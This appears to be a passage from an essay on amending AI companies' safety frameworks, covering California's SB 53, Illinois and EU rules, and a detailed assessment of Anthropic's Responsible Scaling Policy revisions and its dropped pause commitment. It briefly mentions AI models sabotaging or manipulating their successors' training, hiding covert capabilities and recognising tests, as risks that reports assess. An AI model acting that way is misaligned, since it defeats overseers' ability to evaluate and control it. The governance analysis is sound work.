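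A company can also change how it interprets its framework without changing the text, as critics said OpenAI did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It then has no duty to publish the change, though a court could still find that it failed to comply with the framework. The law's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers what a company says about its compliance, but doesn't excuse a failure to comply.

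Whether the 30-day rule applies also depends on which document counts as the framework. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says in a footnote that it uses separate compliance frameworks to meet the requirements of laws, such as SB 53, that define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. A change to Anthropic's best-known safety document may therefore not trigger the rule.

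Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). His suit against OpenAI in November 2026 is the most prominent action so far, but the claims reported in the press rest on other laws. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A judgment on those claims alone would not settle what it means to comply with a framework.

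The suit could still matter for published principles, because the attorney general also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, the Associated Press reports. An ordinary law against misleading the public can apply to a promise that no AI statute mentions. The attorney general is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), so the total depends on how a court counts violations. It would take 400 to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

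From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish material updates within 30 days and have a third party audit their compliance every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). California's failed 2024 bill had a similar audit requirement, but SB 53 does not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its text could notice that the company has started to interpret the text differently without editing it, unless the auditor accepts the company's account of what the text means.

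The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused. When signatories review their frameworks, they have to report whether they failed to follow them at any point, and why. The AI Office receives the full text, so its staff can compare passages that the public never sees. The public may get only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026, so it had little time to build a record of enforcement by the end of November.

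Anthropic goes further than either law in one respect, because it keeps its old goals public. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists targets for security and other protections, and it promises to try not to lower them just because it can't meet them. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it archives the old wording with the date and a reason. The goals are not binding. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suspects that they are outside the main policy because Anthropic updates them so often.

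The archive lets readers judge the reasons for themselves. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved a security project's deadline, then ten days away, to 30 September and said it was putting the resources into a more valuable goal. That may be true, but a company that had fallen behind would say the same. A June copy of the roadmap gives 15 September in the project's heading and 30 September in the list of changes, probably by mistake. Outsiders can catch such mistakes only if they keep their own copies.

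Another entry shows why the word "clarified" needs checking. Anthropic had said it would update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. It called the change a clarification, but the new rule allows a longer delay. Suppose Anthropic revises the constitution internally on 1 January and first deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. The old wording, read naturally, would require publication by 1 April, while the new wording gives Anthropic until 29 September. The new rule is still sensible, since a draft that never shapes a deployed model matters less.

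In October Anthropic retired the whole goal that this was part of. It admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's behaviour less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. That result could mean that the check was unnecessary or that it didn't work. Anthropic could find out which by planting a few contradictions in the data and seeing whether the check detects them.

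The archive can't show changes in how Anthropic reads its rules. Under its main policy, a designated officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy does not require the company to publish them.

### An amendment procedure

A company can combine the best parts of these arrangements. In an emergency, it should be free to tighten a principle at once and complete the other steps afterwards. It should loosen a principle only after completing the first five steps. For example, it should complete those five before it replaces thirty days of testing by two outside laboratories with three days of automated testing.

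1. Give the reason, including what has changed since the company adopted the old text. "Automated tests now find in three days what chemists found in thirty" is a reason that evidence could refute. "We need to move faster" would justify any change.

2. State the invariant, meaning what must stay the same. Here it might be that a chemistry graduate cannot get a working nerve-agent recipe from any model the company releases. If the company wants to change that too, it is replacing its principle and should say so.

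3. Judge the fixed test cases again under both texts, using the company's interpreters and an outside panel, and publish every case in which the answer changes. For a new testing method, run both methods on the same models, including some that the company has deliberately made dangerous. If the laboratories catch 20 dangerous models and the automated tests catch 19 of them, the company should explain the miss before it switches.

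4. Publish the draft and invite outside comment for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Ask people who would suffer from a mistake as well as customers and competitors. Publish the objections with the company's answers, and record the proposals it rejected, so that later interpreters know what the new words were not supposed to mean.

5. Publish a dated comparison of the old and new texts before the change takes effect. Marking the altered words is not enough, especially after a complete rewrite, so list each duty that the company has added, removed, strengthened or weakened. Call a change a clarification only if it alters no answer in the test cases. Keep the old text online.

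6. Set a review date, name the person who will carry out the review, and decide in advance what happens if nobody does. A loosened rule should lapse on that date unless the directors renew it. If the company adopts the three-day test on 1 March 2027 for one year and forgets to review it, the thirty-day rule returns on 1 March 2028.

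## A worked judgement: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, which is enough of a record to judge the policy. It was the first safety framework from an AI company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known commitment, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic says it was being realistic about what one company can do alone, while critics say it broke its promise.

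### The versions with a pause commitment

The policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and tested for the capabilities that would move a model up a level. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. In the 2023 text, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind.

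That text also let Anthropic's board revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Anthropic expected most revisions to be incremental. Anthropic might also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes the policy's example of a "clearly bad actor" so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent. A competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have qualified as an emergency.

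Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the emergency exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The company said it would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic (2026) does not mention it in the long description of that update on its policy page.

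The page gives more detail about lapses. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. That margin was meant to ensure that a model trained with six times as much computing power would still be below the danger level. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and changed the policy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and noting that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. These changes were reasonable, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones, but both moved the policy closer to what the company had already done.

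Some revisions added duties. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In May it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had therefore eased the requirement just before first having to meet it, though it published a marked-up comparison of the two versions.

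By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching the lower of the two research thresholds, which covered a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, then removed the threshold two weeks later in version 3.0 of the policy.

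| Version | In force from | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels; a pause if safeguards lag; exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards; tests every six months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
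| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; own plans separated from advice to the industry; roadmap and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold defined more exactly; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
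| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Policy described as voluntary, with legal duties left to separate frameworks |

### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. One is that developers of sufficiently dangerous models should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Another is that security should be good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it will strive to advance these recommendations but does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

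Anthropic's commitments that apply regardless of what its rivals do are more modest. It will keep at least the ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, such as manipulating how its successors are trained, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. If AI could double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, a commitment that Williams and Freund first left out and later added.

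| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, as an exception | Anthropic starts lower, and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Theft by a hostile state | Protection required at a later safety level | Protection recommended to the industry |
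| Automated AI research | Affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Roadmap goals once AI can double the pace of progress |

Anthropic could still delay a model, but mainly when it is ahead. Suppose it trains a model that might help someone design a new pathogen, and adequate safeguards are six months away. Under the 2023 text, it would wait six months. Under version 3.0, it would be expected to wait if its nearest rival were a year behind. If a rival already had a similar model, Anthropic could go ahead, on the grounds that its own model added little to the danger. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve a report explaining this. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes the change similarly.

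Anthropic offers more information in place of the pause commitment. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated, non-binding goals. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Companies already published reports on individual models, but in a Risk Report Anthropic has to estimate the overall danger and explain why it went ahead. It can therefore state in one document that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and justify adding to that risk.

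Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example of the result. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It then lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not a disinterested party.

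Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if it had redacted the report significantly and the model was "highly capable", meaning that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. In February Anthropic said none of its models required a review yet, though it was running trials. The April amendment improved the policy by letting the Trust request a review. In October, thezvi reported that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

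### The record since February 2026

Anthropic described its first edits to version 3.0 as clarifications. The research threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the pace. Suppose AI doubles what each researcher gets done, but capabilities improve only 40% faster because experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold if it were defined by productivity, but not under the reading it chose. Anthropic may well have meant this all along, but the choice made the threshold harder to reach.

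The same update stated that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing". Any company is free to pause its own work, so this sentence does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

In November Anthropic appears to have triggered one of the new rules. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item from Techkoll, cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy shortly before selling shares to the public, but does not identify which part. The research threshold is the obvious candidate, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's figure doesn't show that Anthropic crossed the threshold, however, because the threshold's baseline is 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic did cross it, version 3.0 required the company to pursue its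 roadmap goals but did not require it to stop.

Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. The company also held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues.

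Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it was putting off a training run for more than a month. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

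The delay is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it also shows that in February the company gave up a pause that outsiders could in principle check. Under the old design, a pause would start when a safeguard failed and end once a safeguard worked. The November delay began because Amodei thought it wise, and it will end when he and his colleagues are satisfied.

### The case for honest adaptation

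In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes. Engineers had built better filters against biological weapons because ASL-3 required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. The post then gives three reasons for the rewrite.

One reason is that the tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish the company has more powerful models. The other reasons are that governments had not acted as Anthropic hoped, and that safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible without government help.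 Anthropic cites a finding by the research organization RAND that the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund also argue that a company's staff have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would stop its work. A company that can proceed after admitting a danger may admit it sooner. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but came to prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

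Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had also wanted such policies to give lawmakers tested practices. A safeguard is easier to require by law if many developers already use it. He writes that this benefit does not depend on the commitments being "ironclad". He is right, but this was one of several purposes, and a reader in 2023 could hardly have guessed that the commitment to pause mattered less than giving lawmakers tested practices.

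Some of Anthropic's reasons are weaker than others. A company can keep a pause commitment even when tests are uncertain, by assuming that a model is dangerous until it can show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. If the necessary safeguards are impossible, Anthropic can still keep its promise by not building the model, which is the situation the policy existed for. RAND's highest security level is also a poor example, because the standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was one level lower.

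The remaining argument, about competition, is much better. Anthropic says that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if Anthropic leads and 6% if a rival does. A pause that only hands over the lead then raises the risk. But Williams and Freund think a pause could have alarmed governments into acting. If the chance of that is *p*, and government action would cut the risk to 1%, the risk after a pause is 6 − 5*p* per cent, which is below 4% when *p* is greater than 0.4. Nobody knows *p*, and the difference between 4% and 6% is also an assumption. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept the pause.

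### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

If we judge only by the policy's text, Anthropic had a right to make the change. The policy said from the start that the board could revise it, and since 2024 it had included a broad exception for competition. Karnofsky describes the old pause commitments as "implied". A company spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had said "from the beginning" that it would need to revise the policy rapidly.

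The earlier texts support this less well than the spokesperson suggests. In 2023 Anthropic expected most revisions to be incremental, but it describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. The February post also says that Anthropic "hoped" to develop the higher safety levels in more detail, whereas in the 2023 text it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 in May 2025 and never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, so it is claiming that safeguards it promised to define, but didn't, might prove impossible to implement.

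On the separate question of what Anthropic led people to expect, the critics have the stronger case. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher involved in drafting the policy, published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Readers had to find the footnote to learn that Anthropic might not keep this commitment if a rival was careless.

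Some critics also report that Anthropic staff told them the policy was binding. Private conversations are hard to check, and the staff may have believed what they said. But Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people relied on the promises when making important decisions. This is easy to believe, because a researcher choosing between two laboratories might well have taken a lower offer from the one that had promised to stop. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the rewrite of the policy, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

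Anthropic therefore didn't break the policy's rules by changing them, but it disappointed an expectation it had encouraged and benefited from. Calling that a broken promise seems fair. The evidence doesn't show that its leaders intended this in 2023. They may have expected to keep the commitment and underestimated how hard that would be.

### The policy's aim and its thresholds

Almost anyone could accept the original justification, that nobody should release a model that helps people make plagues until it has safeguards. The justification for version 3.0 also requires believing that the world is safer with Anthropic in front. OpenAI and xAI could each make the same argument for themselves, with Anthropic as the less responsible developer, and if all three act on it, none of them will stop.

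Every company faces the competition problem, so Anthropic could have given a neutral justification by saying only that a lone pause does little good, without ranking itself above its rivals. The rules it recommends to the industry are stricter than those it follows, and they would bind Anthropic too if governments adopted them. This counts in favour of its aim, but its private motives remain unknown.

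The thresholds were workable where Anthropic had defined the safeguards that followed from them. ASL-3 required engineers to build safeguards by a deadline, and they did. At the next level, Anthropic couldn't measure whether a model had reached the thresholds, and it hadn't written the safeguards. Mowshowitz relays two criticisms of this. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford thinks Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet its own recommendations while it is ahead. A commenter called aysja thinks it is a bad sign in itself that the company can't measure the capabilities that should trigger a pause.

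### Who decided

Anthropic wrote the policy, tested its own models, judged whether they had crossed the thresholds and decided when to change the text. With Claude Opus 4.6, it had to judge whether its newest model had crossed a threshold that would have required new work from the company, using evidence it considered too subjective. Its answer may have been right, and it did not hide its doubts, but no outsider could overrule it.

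Oversight has improved since then. The Trust can request a review, METR has spent weeks inside the company, and employees can ask informally about possible violations without filing a report. None of this lets an outsider enforce a pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that he sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

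### How Anthropic's reputation affected the verdict

Anthropic's good reputation seems to have influenced its critics and its defenders in opposite ways. People who had trusted it felt betrayed, while a company that had never promised a pause faced no such anger. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories to the MisAnthropic Statement, which lists the dropped commitment among its charges. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is similar to Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but no comparable statement singles out OpenAI for it.

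Anthropic's defenders also argue from its record. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode published nine criticisms of the company, including that version 3.0 abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In a long reply, much of which thezvi reproduces, Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year. It had supported SB 53, accepted biology filters so strict that they frustrate legitimate scientists, and withheld its Mythos models from general release between February and June. He thinks withholding the models lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

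These sacrifices make it harder to believe that Anthropic dropped the pause because it had stopped caring about safety. But they don't answer Calvin's point about the policy, because making sacrifices elsewhere doesn't repair a broken promise. The delay of Mythos counts slightly against the rewrite, because it suggests that Anthropic could hold back a model for four months without falling behind permanently.

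A fairer test would be to give reviewers the texts of versions 2.2 and 3.0, telling half of them that Anthropic wrote both and the rest that an unnamed company did. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of the anger or forgiveness was a response to the texts rather than to Anthropic.

### What pressure applied

The pressure Anthropic acknowledged was competition, but the company was also raising money on a scale that made a long pause expensive. City AM put its value at about $380 billion in February, and in November it sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a price at which investors expect new models.

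The Pentagon is a less likely cause, although version 3.0 took effect on the day Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him his deadline. Hegseth was demanding wider uses of Claude and had no evident interest in the pause commitment. The versions of the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) are also dated 19 February, so the company had prepared at least that part before the meeting.

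Investors may be less impatient than the argument about competition assumes. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the six-week delay, though Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February Anthropic had argued that it could not bind itself to stop while others continued, yet in November it postponed a training run while they did. The two can be consistent, since Anthropic chose the length of the November delay and could not have known how long a pause under the old policy would last. It could still have promised something in between, such as a delay of up to three months whenever a required safeguard was missing.

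### Whether the change was visible and justified

Anthropic published the rewrite with a date, kept the old versions online and explained its reasons at some length, which is more than SB 53 requires. People could dispute those reasons, and they did.

The weakest part is how Anthropic described the loss. The announcement never uses the word "pause". It refers to restructuring the policy and to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Karnofsky was much plainer in his own post, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". Anthropic also published marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its policy page lists none for 3.0. Anthropic could easily have published a one-page list of the duties it had removed, but Williams and Freund had to compile one.

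The announcement and the new policy also carry the same date, so the public had no chance to object before the change took effect. No emergency required this, since Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels. It could have published a draft in January and invited comments, which would have given people who had relied on the old commitment time to argue for a narrower exception or to leave.

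The timing and direction of the change are the best evidence for capture. Anthropic removed a research threshold just as its models approached it, and the people who would have had to do the extra work decided it was no longer necessary. But it then strengthened the Trust's powers within ten weeks, gave METR access and delayed a training run. It would have had little reason to do any of this if it had rewritten the policy only for convenience, though it may have been repairing its reputation before selling shares. Honest adaptation under commercial pressure is the most likely explanation, but the record doesn't rule out the others.

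From 2023 to early 2026, Anthropic's policy was that it would not go ahead with a model whose risks it couldn't keep acceptable, and this was the point that was supposed to stay fixed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may go ahead if it explains itself and a rival is close enough. However sincerely it was made, this change was more than an amendment, and Anthropic should have announced it as a new principle with a new name.
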